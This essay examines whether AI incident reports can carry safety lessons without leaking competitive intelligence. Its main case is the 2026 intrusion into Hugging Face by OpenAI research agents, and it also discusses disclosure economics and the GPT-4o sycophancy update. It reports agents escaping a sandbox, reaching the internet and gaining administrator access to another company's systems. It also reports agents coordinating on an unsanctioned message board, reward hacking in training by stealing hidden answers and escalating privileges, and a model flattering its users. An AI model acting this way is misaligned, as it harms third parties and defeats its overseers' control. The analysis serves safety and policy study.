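# What AI incident reports reveal to competitors, and whether the safety lesson depends on it

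## AI incident reports, safety lessons and the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted outside its limits in a way that could have. This includes failures that a company finds in its own training runs and tests, even if nobody outside notices them. Companies that build AI models sometimes publish accounts of such failures so that others can avoid them. If an account is detailed enough to help other engineers, rivals may also learn from it how the company trains and guards its models, what the models can do, and which ones it has yet to release. Since the summer of 2026, there has been a large public record with which to test whether companies can share the warning without revealing this information to rivals.

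In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the models as agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one, and kept them in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no direct route to the internet. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a small team of outside investigators have each published an account.

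### What a full report contains

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) use a narrower definition of an incident in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, counting events involving the use of AI agents that directly or indirectly cause harm. Under that definition, OpenAI probably had nothing to report in mid-May 2026, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another on a channel that OpenAI had not given them. The wider definition covers that period, when a warning would have done the most good. They also argue that structured information about an incident, such as the prompts an agent received, helps explain its cause, and that existing reporting processes do not provide enough of it.

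A full report has seven parts. The 38-page technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026 includes some material on each.

| Part | What OpenAI supplied |
|---|---|
| Sequence of events | A list of events from 20 April to 20 July, each timed to the minute |
| Model involved | Two models, one on sale and one for internal research only |
| Training | Examples of misbehaviour that earned a reward in training, with graphs of how often it occurred |
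| Test conditions | The test itself, the protections OpenAI had left off, and how long agents could work |
| Safeguards that failed | The isolation of the sandbox, the handling of early alerts, and monitoring that did not cover these tests |
| Cause | Three contributing factors |
| Remedy | A plan covering security, monitoring, incident response and alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend) |

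The victim of an intrusion can report only part of what happened. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face described the intruder's movements through its systems and said it did not know which model was behind them. Information about the model's identity, its training and the conditions of the test had to come from OpenAI.

METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI models can do, wants investigators to examine causes more deeply than OpenAI's report does. According to The Decoder, it proposes that they be able to search training data for earlier cases of the same behaviour, and ideally run experiments that remove parts of the data to see what difference those parts made. The findings would come directly from training data, the material a developer guards most closely.

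### The safety lesson and competitive intelligence

A safety lesson is a statement about an incident that lets another developer change its practices to prevent or catch a similar failure. Competitive intelligence is information about a firm that a rival can use to choose its own research, products, prices or timing.

OpenAI's report has examples of both. ExploitGym, the benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in use that July, has 898 tasks, each of which requires a model to turn a specified software weakness into a working attack. They include 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks its agents mentioned to one another came from those 198. Other laboratories can learn from this to check for impossible tasks before setting persistent agents to work on them, and to give agents an acceptable way to stop and report that a task is broken. They can do this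 without knowing anything about OpenAI's models.

Elsewhere in the same report, OpenAI describes the model that did most of the damage as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. It says the more damaging model was trained for persistence and for collaboration among agents. This is competitive intelligence, because rivals learn what OpenAI has been working on and roughly how large a model it has been using to do it.

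These two examples are easy to separate, because each is in its own sentence and neither depends on the other. With persistence, the safety lesson is harder to separate from the commercial information. OpenAI names persistence as a cause of the intrusion, so a laboratory about to train its own model to keep going for longer has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to know that OpenAI did this and what followed. The test for each part of the report is therefore whether OpenAI could have given other developers the safety lesson without also giving its rivals the commercial information.

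### From the first signs to disclosure

The trouble began while OpenAI was training several research models in May and June with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. On 8 May one agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on files on the internet, which the agent could not reach. The agent worked at it for a long time and tried to get the files through an internal service that supplied software packages. On 12 May another agent, also missing a file, left a note on that service asking whether any other agent had it. More notes followed, until agents were using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

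On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the volume of agent activity took down the package service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, rebuilt it, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. OpenAI's two accounts of 26 August differ slightly in how strongly they fault the response. The technical report says early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a plainer summary for general readers, says they "should have".

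By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. The intrusion into Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. In under 13 hours the agents went from running commands in one part of Hugging Face's production systems to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The damage to Hugging Face's customers was much smaller than that access would have allowed. According to the company's own summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the intruder opened was five datasets apparently connected to ExploitGym or a related benchmark. Hugging Face's reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions and starts on 9 July, two days before OpenAI's start date, because it includes a preparatory stage on another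 company's service.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, unaware of its own part, asked Hugging Face as a customer whether the intruder had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about odd activity on its own systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files their agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July, attributing the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it added that the second model was an internal prototype it had never planned to release.

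### Two models and three stated causes

The internal-only research model, which a small number of OpenAI staff used, drove the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol played a lesser part: its agents repeated one of the attacks and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Neither model was running with the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get. OpenAI had deliberately left off, among others, the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work, because the test was meant to find the most the models could do.

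OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long tasks, and messages from other agents that drew a model away from its goal.

Impossible tasks mattered because they can lead to reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. An agent that cannot solve a problem may look for the answer elsewhere or for a weakness in the scoring, and persistence gives it time to do so. Agents with a larger token budget (the amount of text, counted in word fragments, that a model may produce while working) were more likely to probe their surroundings and end up on the message board. Some of the budgets in this test were far larger than OpenAI's products allow.

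Messages on the board led at least some agents to take part. One agent had written in its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but it carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Others, apparently a small minority, read the board, called the activity unethical and left. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began joined in, though some perhaps only briefly.

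OpenAI's own chronology makes it difficult to fully accept its description of all this as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". An impossible task and a note to other agents had already come together on 12 May, in an ordinary training run, and the notes multiplied from there. The scale was new in July, as was a test devoted entirely to breaking into systems.

Accounts also differ on what the agents were after. Hugging Face concluded that the intruder meant to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's July notice gave the same explanation. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". To Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' reasoning, the attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents already had answers that would have passed, but they wrongly assumed in their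 reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not.

The two explanations lead to different precautions. A developer who accepts Hugging Face's explanation will hide the answers better, while one who accepts the investigators' explanation will also want to know what its agents infer about how it grades them, which requires access to their chains of thought.

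### The published accounts

The two July notices were short, but together they gave outsiders the outline of the intrusion. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* combined the victim's account from 16 July with the details only OpenAI could provide.

Hugging Face then published a technical timeline of the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates it to 27 July and notes that it gives times to the minute and names each line of attack. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who linked to it the next day under the title *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, thought it doubled as a crash course in modern security, and remarked that he and his readers were still waiting for OpenAI to explain how the agent had left its sandbox. Defenders could therefore already learn a good deal from the timeline, although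 Hugging Face could not see into OpenAI's training and other AI developers could not learn from it why a model would do this.

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day the outside investigation appeared (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR conducted the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and was contracting with METR. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises with about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. There was so much text that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public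 information before publication and did so.

The investigation does not check everything in OpenAI's report. Its agreed scope ran from 26 June to 13 July and covered seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they hid it. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how effective the safeguards were, or the planned remedies. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the training history, which is the deepest part of the causal explanation and the part of most interest to a rival.

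*The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page OpenAI was updating in September, explains that the company first understood the intrusion mainly as a security problem but now sees it as the result of models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". From OpenAI's July description, other firms would have learned a lesson about patching and isolation but missed the one about training.

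The completeness of this record is in dispute. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and had made 27 of those cases public. No court has tested the claim.

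## What a competitor gains from a disclosed detail

Engineers read a report on an AI failure to avoid repeating it, but competitors may use it in other ways. A disclosed detail can give a competitor proof that something is possible, a hint about which research direction is promising, a number to calibrate against, a method to copy, or the timing of a release.

### Five uses of a detail

A company deciding whether to attempt a difficult project has to consider that it may be impossible. Another firm's success removes that doubt, even if outsiders don't know how the firm did it. After the Hugging Face intrusion, developers knew that existing models, working in large numbers and without their usual safeguards, could gain administrator-level access to another company's systems in under 13 hours. That would encourage a firm building automated security tests. Product launches also show what is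 possible, but an incident report can do so for a model that no customer has used.

A hint about research direction is most useful to a firm that has more ideas than computing power to try them. When OpenAI wrote that it had trained its research model for persistence and for collaboration among agents, rivals learned that OpenAI thought both were worth training for. The hint is fairly weak, because they did not learn how much either one added to the model's abilities. Reports of failures can also help rivals. If a developer reports that a training method taught its model to cheat, rivals can avoid trying that method, and the same sentence is a safety lesson.

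Disclosed numbers help a competitor judge whether it is ahead or behind. OpenAI disclosed how many ExploitGym tasks no model it tried had solved, and a laboratory with access to the benchmark can compare that number with its own count. Token budgets are also informative. A firm that has been giving its agents a tenth as many tokens may conclude that it has been underestimating what they can do.

A method is usually the most valuable detail for a competitor to copy and the easiest for a reviewer to spot. It might be the exact reward, the mix of practice tasks or the instructions that agents received. Long extracts of a model's reasoning also count as methods, because another developer can train its own model on them (distillation).

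A company that knows when a competitor will release a model can bring forward its own launch, cut prices, or hold back a product that would look weak beside the new one. In its July notice, OpenAI called the second model in the intrusion "pre-release". Until the correction a week later, a rival could reasonably have taken this misleading word to mean that a launch was coming, and changed its plans.

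A reviewer who removes only the methods from a report will miss most of what helps competitors. Rivals can learn that a better model exists from a phrase as short as "even more capable".

### How small details combine

A harmless statement can become revealing when a competitor combines it with others. In July, OpenAI said that its research model was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in August it said that the two were comparable in scale. Together, these statements suggest that the extra ability did not come mainly from size, and OpenAI's remark about persistence and collaboration points to a plausible source. The inference could be wrong, since "comparable" is a loose word and OpenAI may have made other changes that it did not mention, but a rival could still use it to choose between research projects.

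Suppose a rival believes that a competitor's new model owes its lead to one of four equally likely causes: a larger model, better data, longer reinforcement learning, or better software tools around the model. Copying the reinforcement learning would bring in twice what it cost if that were the cause and nothing otherwise, so the rival needs a better than even chance to invest. If one sentence in an incident report rules out size, the chance rises from one in four to one in three. A second sentence that rules out data raises it to one in two, and a third that rules out tools leaves reinforcement learning as the only possible cause. Any one of these sentences alone would raise the chance only to one in three, too low to justify investing, so a reviewer who checked them separately would approve all three.

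The sentences may also come from different authors. OpenAI could remove details from the outside investigators' text, so it could check how that text and its own report would read side by side. It could not remove details from the timeline Hugging Face had published a month earlier.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, include logs of real-world incidents among the commercially sensitive information that competitors could exploit. This makes sense if competitors can combine details, because a log contains many small ones and its author cannot know which of them a competitor is missing.

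### What firms do with rivals' disclosures

Accounting researchers have studied the same problem in the documents that American companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Much of this work builds on a model that Robert Verrecchia published in 1983 to explain why a manager might withhold news. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015), a set of lecture slides, explains the model.

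A manager receives a signal, y, about what the firm is really worth, u. The signal is accurate on average but noisy. The manager can publish it or stay silent, and wants the highest possible price for the firm. Publishing takes a fixed amount, c, off the firm's value, because competitors and others can use the information against it. Investors who hear nothing assume that the signal fell below some threshold, x, and price the firm accordingly. The threshold settles at the point where publishing and silence bring the same price:

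E[u | y = x] − c − R(u | y = x) = E[u | y ≤ x] − R(u | y ≤ x)

E is the value investors expect given what they know, and R is the amount they subtract for uncertainty. Verrecchia proved that exactly one threshold solves this whenever c is above zero, and that the threshold rises with c.

A simpler version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a firm is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, the manager knows the exact figure, and investors do not mind uncertainty. If every firm worth less than x stays silent, investors price a silent firm at the average, x/2. A firm worth x gets x − c by publishing, where c is the cost of publishing. The two are equal when x = 2c, so firms worth less than 20 stay silent if publishing costs 10, and firms worth less than 40 stay silent if it costs 20. If publishing costs nothing, every firm publishes, because the most valuable silent firm always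 gains by publishing, which lowers the average for the rest until none has a reason to stay silent.

When publishing has a cost, investors cannot tell whether a silent firm has bad news or good news that was not worth the cost. Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, reports Verrecchia's later result that more precise information lowers the threshold for disclosure, because withholding it hurts the firm more.

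Two of the model's assumptions do not fit AI incidents. The first is that investors know the manager has received a signal, so they can hold silence against the firm. When a developer catches a failure in its own training runs, outsiders usually do not know there is anything to report. OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' message board in May, and nobody outside could have penalized the company for staying silent. The second assumption is that publishing costs the same whatever the news is, but a serious incident may take more explaining than a minor one and so give rivals more to use.

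The part of the model that does apply is its prediction that developers will publish less if they expect to lose more to rivals by publishing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, takes this for granted. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says the value of sharing erodes quickly if participants fear competitive disadvantage, among other things. The Forum has an interest here, because its members would also like protection from regulators and lawsuits.

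Firms often appear to accept worse terms with investors to keep information from competitors. They can ask the SEC for permission to redact parts of the contracts they have to file. *Redacted Disclosure* (Verrecchia and Weber, 2006) found that firms were more likely to do so if they were in a competitive industry or losing money, and less likely if they were issuing long-term debt. When firms redacted, their shares became harder to trade. Dealers widened the part of the gap between buying and selling prices that protects them against better-informed traders, and turnover fell. Of 2,199 firms that went public between 1996 and 2011, about 40% redacted at least one important agreement, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Redacting Proprietary Information and IPOs*.

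The kind of information matters as well. Tian and Yu (2018), in *Redact When Competitors Act*, collected redactions from new contracts by hand and sorted the contracts into six types. Firms redacted more when products in their market were changing quickly, and when new rivals with similar products had more cash or less debt than they did. Redacting firms went on to gain market share and earn higher returns, but only where the threat from rivals was high, and the gains were concentrated among firms that redacted contracts for research and development or for licences. Tian and Yu warn that this does not prove redaction caused the gains, and a firm with a promising secret would probably have done well anyway. The finding is still relevant to AI because a research contract is the closest thing in a company's filings to an account of how a developer trained a model.

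Bernard, Blackburne and Thornock (2020), in *Information Flows among Rivals and Corporate Investment*, studied the firms that read their rivals' filings. The SEC logs every download from EDGAR, its public database of filings. They traced the internet addresses in the logs to their owners, picked out the public companies by hand, and dropped any year in which an address had belonged to somebody else. Their sample covers 579 firms between 2004 and 2015 and has 252,370 observations, each for one firm, one rival and one year.

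Most firms ignored most of their rivals. The median number of downloads was zero and the average about one, partly because the researchers defined rivals broadly. Firms read more when they had more to gain. Bernard and colleagues measured a firm's prospects by comparing its market value with the value of its assets in its accounts. A one-standard-deviation rise in this measure for the reading firm went with about 5% more downloads of each rival's filings, and the same rise for the rival went with about 3% more. Firms also read less after two outside shocks to their prospects. When cuts to US government spending hurt firms that sold to the government, their downloads of each other's filings fell by about 59%. When cuts in import tariffs exposed manufacturers to more foreign competition, their downloads fell by about 13%.

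Reading also predicted what firms did next. When a firm's downloads about a rival rose by one standard deviation, the odds that it would buy that rival the following year were 55% to 61% higher. Firms that read more about a rival moved their capital and research spending closer to the rival's, but their products became less like the rival's. In terms of the five uses, they seem to have calibrated against the spending figures and taken the product information as a hint about where not to compete. So a laboratory that learns that OpenAI is working on persistence might decide to work on something else.

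*Information Flows* cannot show that the reading caused the decisions. A firm that has already decided to buy a competitor will also read that competitor's filings, and the two shocks help explain why firms read but do not show what the reading led to. The result on research spending also weakens somewhat when extreme values are handled differently. The sample leans towards large, profitable companies and misses American firms' reading about most foreign rivals, which do not file with the SEC.

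This evidence applies even less directly to AI incident reports. Company filings are compulsory, largely audited and similar from year to year, while an incident report is usually a voluntary one-off. Firms whose product markets were changing quickly downloaded fewer of their rivals' filings, and Bernard and colleagues connect this to a theory that useful information is harder to extract from filings in unstable markets. Rivals may still gain from incident reports even though AI is changing very quickly, because the reports can be more current than annual filings, which mostly look back over a year. OpenAI's report appeared about five weeks after the last events it described, before its details were out of date.

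The studies are good evidence that firms read what rivals publish and guard research details with particular care, but they can't be used to estimate how much a competitor gains from a single disclosed sentence.

Information can also be useful to a rival without harming the firm that disclosed it. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, an accounting paper, defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's future cash flows. Competitive intelligence is broader and includes anything a rival can use to make a choice. If a rival learns that OpenAI is already strong in an area and stays out of it, both companies may be better off. A developer that withholds everything its rivals might want to know will therefore withhold more than it needs to.

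### Openness and the race between developers

The cost in Verrecchia's model falls on the firm that publishes, and the public has no obvious reason to care if one AI company loses ground to another. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about the long-term risks of AI, gave a reason to care in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. He thought more openness would mostly do good in the short term.

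Bostrom was concerned about the later period when the most advanced systems are close to being built. A developer with a comfortable lead can stop to add a safety measure that slows its work or weakens its model. But if openness about code and science, and possibly about capabilities, has let others catch up, a developer that stops will lose the race to one that skipped the measure. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and goals was plausibly good in both the short and long term.

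If Bostrom is right, an incident report that gives rivals a method or a strong hint matters to everyone, because it shortens the lead that might have given the leading company time to be cautious. One weakness in his argument is that it assumes the leader will use its lead for safety. In July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests only two days after opening a security incident. A defender of Bostrom could answer that a company hurries like this because it feels its rivals close behind, but the July record is not enough to tell whether that is true.

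A second weakness is that safety techniques and capabilities are hard to separate. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose a reporting system that depends on separating them. Governments would receive everything. Other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks, harms and precautions, but developers would have to contribute their own reports to get it. An incident report for other developers would describe the hazardous use of the model but leave out its architecture, training methods, computing power and data. Kolt and colleagues admit that the two kinds of information overlap a great deal. Their example is an alignment technique, which is both a precaution and an improvement to what the developer can build.

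A rule against disclosing training methods would have kept the Hugging Face incident report from linking the intrusion to training for persistence. A laboratory about to train its own agents to persist would then not have received the most relevant warning.

The Frontier Model Forum restricts how its members use shared information rather than what they share. Under an agreement signed in March 2025, members may use what they receive from each other only for listed safety purposes, such as detecting threats, testing models and improving safeguards. This matters because the company that needs a warning is often also the one that might exploit it. The restriction is probably most useful for methods, which a company has to adopt deliberately and which may leave traces in its code. It is less useful for proof that something is possible, because a researcher cannot choose to forget that an approach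 worked. The agreement also permits use for "safety-specific model development practices", which brings back the overlap that Kolt and colleagues describe.

### The deletion test

A developer still has to decide which details to publish. One way is a deletion test, in which the developer considers whether removing a detail from the report would change a rival's plans and whether it would change another developer's precautions. The two answers sort details into four groups, shown here with examples from OpenAI's report.

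| | Useful to rivals | Of little use to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **Needed for the lesson** | The training for persistence that came before the intrusion: reword it, or tell fewer people | The impossible tasks in the test: publish |
| **Not needed for the lesson** | The model's size relative to GPT-5.6 Sol: leave out | The exact minute of an alert: keep or drop, as the reader prefers |

Some of these placements are debatable. A laboratory might want to know the model's size to judge whether its own models are large enough to behave the same way.

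American securities law has a similar test. Since April 2019, according to KMK Law's *Procedures for Exhibit Redactions and Confidential Treatment Extensions*, a company has been able to redact information from a contract without asking the SEC first, as long as publishing it would cause competitive harm and it is not material (roughly, not important to investors). This matches the lower left cell of the table, with investors in place of other developers. The company has to mark each redaction with brackets so readers can see where it is.

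Thompson, Urcan and Yoon found in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* that companies redacted more often after the change, and that insider trading after redacted filings became more pronounced. Share prices also took longer to absorb news after redacted contracts than after complete ones. They conclude that at least some of the missing information was material. Companies judging their own documents had apparently left out information investors needed, and a developer judging its own incident report has the same temptation.

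The test works best where a little information is enough to justify a precaution but not an investment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival can copy a training method at a cost of 1 and will gain 2 if the method works. Another laboratory can audit its agents for the same flaw at a cost of 1 and will avert a loss of 10 if the flaw is there. Each acts if the chance multiplied by the payoff is greater than the cost, so the rival needs a chance above 0.5 that the method works, and the laboratory needs a chance above 0.1 that the flaw is there. The full report names the training method and adds that it improved the model. A vaguer report replaces this with one sentence, which says only that agents with more time to work were more likely to look for a way out.

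| | Rival's estimate that the method works | Expected gain | Invests? | Laboratory's estimate that it has the flaw | Expected loss averted | Audits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.40 | 0.8 | No | 0.05 | 0.5 | No |
| Full report | 0.60 | 1.2 | Yes | 0.30 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Vaguer sentence | 0.45 | 0.9 | No | 0.25 | 2.5 | Yes |

With the vaguer sentence, the audit still happens but the investment does not. The omitted details were useful to the rival but unnecessary for the lesson, so they belong in the lower left cell. The laboratory can do without them because the loss it fears is ten times the cost of checking. If the loss were smaller, the lesson could depend on those details. For example, if the flaw would cost the laboratory only 3.5, it would audit after the full report, when the expected loss averted is 1.05, but not after the vaguer sentence, when it is 0.875.

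No developer actually knows these estimates. Rivals do not announce how close they are to funding a project, and a laboratory may never have estimated the chance that its own agents have a particular flaw. The developer has to guess, and it can easily persuade itself that nobody else needs a detail it would like to hide.

Readers also start with different estimates. Suppose that each version of the report carries the same weight as evidence for every reader. A second rival that put the chance at 0.47 before reading the vaguer sentence would raise it to about 0.52 and invest. A more sceptical laboratory that began at 0.015 would reach about 0.11 after the full report and audit its agents, but after the vaguer sentence it would reach only 0.09 and do nothing. Vague wording can therefore fail to persuade the readers who most need convincing, and still lead a nearly convinced rival to invest.

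The test can also go wrong because it removes one detail at a time. If two sentences reveal the same secret, a rival can learn it from either one, so deleting just one changes nothing and both appear harmless. A developer would have to test details in groups, and include its own earlier publications and what others have published about the same event.

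## Training data, rewards and training conditions

The deletion test is hardest to apply to details of a model's training, because they often explain why the model misbehaved and are also what a rival would most like to copy.

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text (pretraining), then shapes its behaviour in post-training, partly by showing it good answers and partly through reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, the developer builds environments, each with a task, the software the model may use, and code that scores the result (reward code, or a grader). The score usually depends only on the result, so a model that reaches the right result gets the same score whether or not it did so in the way the designers intended.

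*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a famous example in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, and the error did not show in its scores as long as the coin stayed there.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes several ways training can go wrong. Training may reward a bad behaviour directly. For example, a model that learned to write the expected test answers into its code may go on doing so for customers. Rewarding a mild misbehaviour may also lead to different and worse ones elsewhere. In other cases every training example looks harmless, but the collection is unbalanced and the model learns the wrong lesson. Anthropic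 gives the example of refusals, where a model learns to refuse the right requests only if its examples of refusing and helping are varied and balanced.

An outsider can understand a bad reward from one example, but to understand a problem caused by unbalanced training data, they need to know what the data contained. Developers have good reason to hide that, because a remedy can take a long time to find, while a rival who reads a full description can try it at once. Anthropic says that its remedy for models that resorted to blackmail took several months.

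Anthropic therefore redacted parts of its report. Footnotes mark removals "for intellectual property protection" in several passages on training. The company's rule is to remove commercially sensitive text if publishing it would reveal secrets "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". This is close to the deletion test. Anthropic's technical staff can read the full version, and the company planned to show it to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

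Outsiders search safety documents for clues about training. *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training* (Liu and Hu, 2026) collects what Anthropic disclosed about reward hacking in its model cards, the documents that accompany its models, from Sonnet 3.7 to Mythos Preview. The paper opens with an explanation of why reward hacking is the central problem in this kind of training, so it is probably as useful to people who want to train a coding agent as to people worried about one.

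### What OpenAI disclosed

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI searched records of millions of its models' past attempts, including their chains of thought, for the behaviours it had seen in July. It published two examples of cheating during training.

In one case, an agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden original and compare the outputs with its own version's. The agent found a flaw that let it write files to the place where the original was stored, and used it to get the program and copy it into its submission. The grader rewarded the submission, and training strengthened the behaviour. In an extract that OpenAI published, the agent briefly wondered whether this was permitted: "We exfiltrated package, but allowed? We just need solve. Fine."

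In the other example, an agent had to publish a post with a particular last-updated time on a simulated social media site. The site gave the agent no way to set that time. The agent explored the machine it was running on, found that its browser had root privileges (full control of the machine), used them to give itself the same control, and changed the time. It also received a reward.

OpenAI found that this kind of cheating increased over the research model's training runs. Most of it was simple, such as finding answers on public websites or in the version history of code. OpenAI points out that a good agent should sometimes look for shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide what to punish.

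OpenAI also published charts. One shows agents probing the infrastructure around them at a rising rate during a run that contributed to the research model. Two others show that the overall rate of unauthorized messages between agents stayed roughly flat, while the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. According to their captions, the first chart covers "some part of training" and the last has an "expanded y-axis scale", presumably because serious cases were too rare to show up otherwise.

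OpenAI does not say how large these increases were. It gives no rate for the beginning or end of either one, and does not say which part of the run it plotted. An increase from one attempt in 100,000 to one in 10,000 would fit the description, and so would an increase from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Other developers could use exact rates to judge whether their own were unusual. Rivals would learn mainly how well OpenAI had kept its training tasks free of flaws, which would be of some use to them but would not show them how to do the same.

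OpenAI is equally vague about the training for collaboration. Some of its models can delegate work to other agents through an official tool, which it says it switched on for "some fraction of samples". It believes that agents learned from this training that cooperating is worthwhile, and then cooperated on tasks where they did not have the tool. These exchanges often began with notes an agent had written as reminders to itself, and training then reinforced the habit of trading information.

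OpenAI mentions only in passing that it trained the research model while the first message board was open and agents could reach the internet. Rebuilding the package service in July cleared the board, but by then the model had probably learned about the gap in the infrastructure, which would help explain why its agents soon had a new board.

OpenAI writes that the rewarded cheating "may have contributed" to the model's behaviour in the cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* makes a stronger claim, describing the rewards as the mechanism that turned a months-long breakout into a learned habit.

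The deletion test gives different results for these details, and the library task has to be split in two.

| Detail | What a rival gains | What another developer loses if it is missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring a rebuilt library against a hidden original | A way to make and grade many programming tasks | Little | Reword |
| Reaching the original through the testing tool | Little | An example of a test that exposes its own answer | Publish |
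| The social site with no way to set the time | A sign that OpenAI trains on simulated websites | An example of an instruction that the tools cannot carry out | Publish |
| Rewards for unintended solutions | The same warning everyone else gets | The reason the behaviour spread | Publish |
| Training for persistence and collaboration | A research direction | The reason to watch this kind of training closely | Reword, or tell fewer people |
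| The share of training with collaboration switched on | A number to copy | Little | Leave out, as OpenAI did |
| Training while the message board was open | Almost nothing | The reason to check which services agents can write to | Publish |
| Charts of rising misbehaviour | A rough measure of how clean the training was | Proof that a developer can see the problem growing | Publish, with numbers |

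The description of the library task could be reduced to one sentence saying that an agent reached the hidden answer through the tool meant only for checking its work. This would omit the idea of turning existing software into training tasks, but other developers don't need that idea to check their own testing tools.

A rival can learn a little more by reading the examples together. The agent that left the first note in May needed a protein database file, and another had to complete a spreadsheet. Together with the library and the social site, these examples give a rough picture of OpenAI's training tasks, which include office work, science, programming and the use of websites. This is not much of a secret, because in April Anthropic had named office tasks, science and mathematics, and the use of graphical interfaces among its own training areas.

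OpenAI's phrasing also contains clues. It refers to "one of the training runs that contributed to the model", from which a rival can infer that there was more than one. Its plan for preventing another incident promises tests of models that it uses "internally or as teachers for distillation", which suggests that it trains some models on the outputs of models it never releases. OpenAI could have given the same advice by telling developers to test every model whose outputs they train on.

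### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had explained a training failure in public once before. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model too eager to please. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI published two accounts within days of each other, so a general explanation can be compared with a more detailed one. In the earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It mentioned training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but as a normal practice and not as the cause.

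OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came out on 2 May. OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked like an improvement by itself. One of them added a reward signal based on user ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment, and did not publish the weight of any signal or say what the primary one was.

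Much of the lesson does not depend on the reward signal. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its launch process. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. Any developer can test for flattery before a launch and let testers' doubts block a release, and OpenAI promised to do both.

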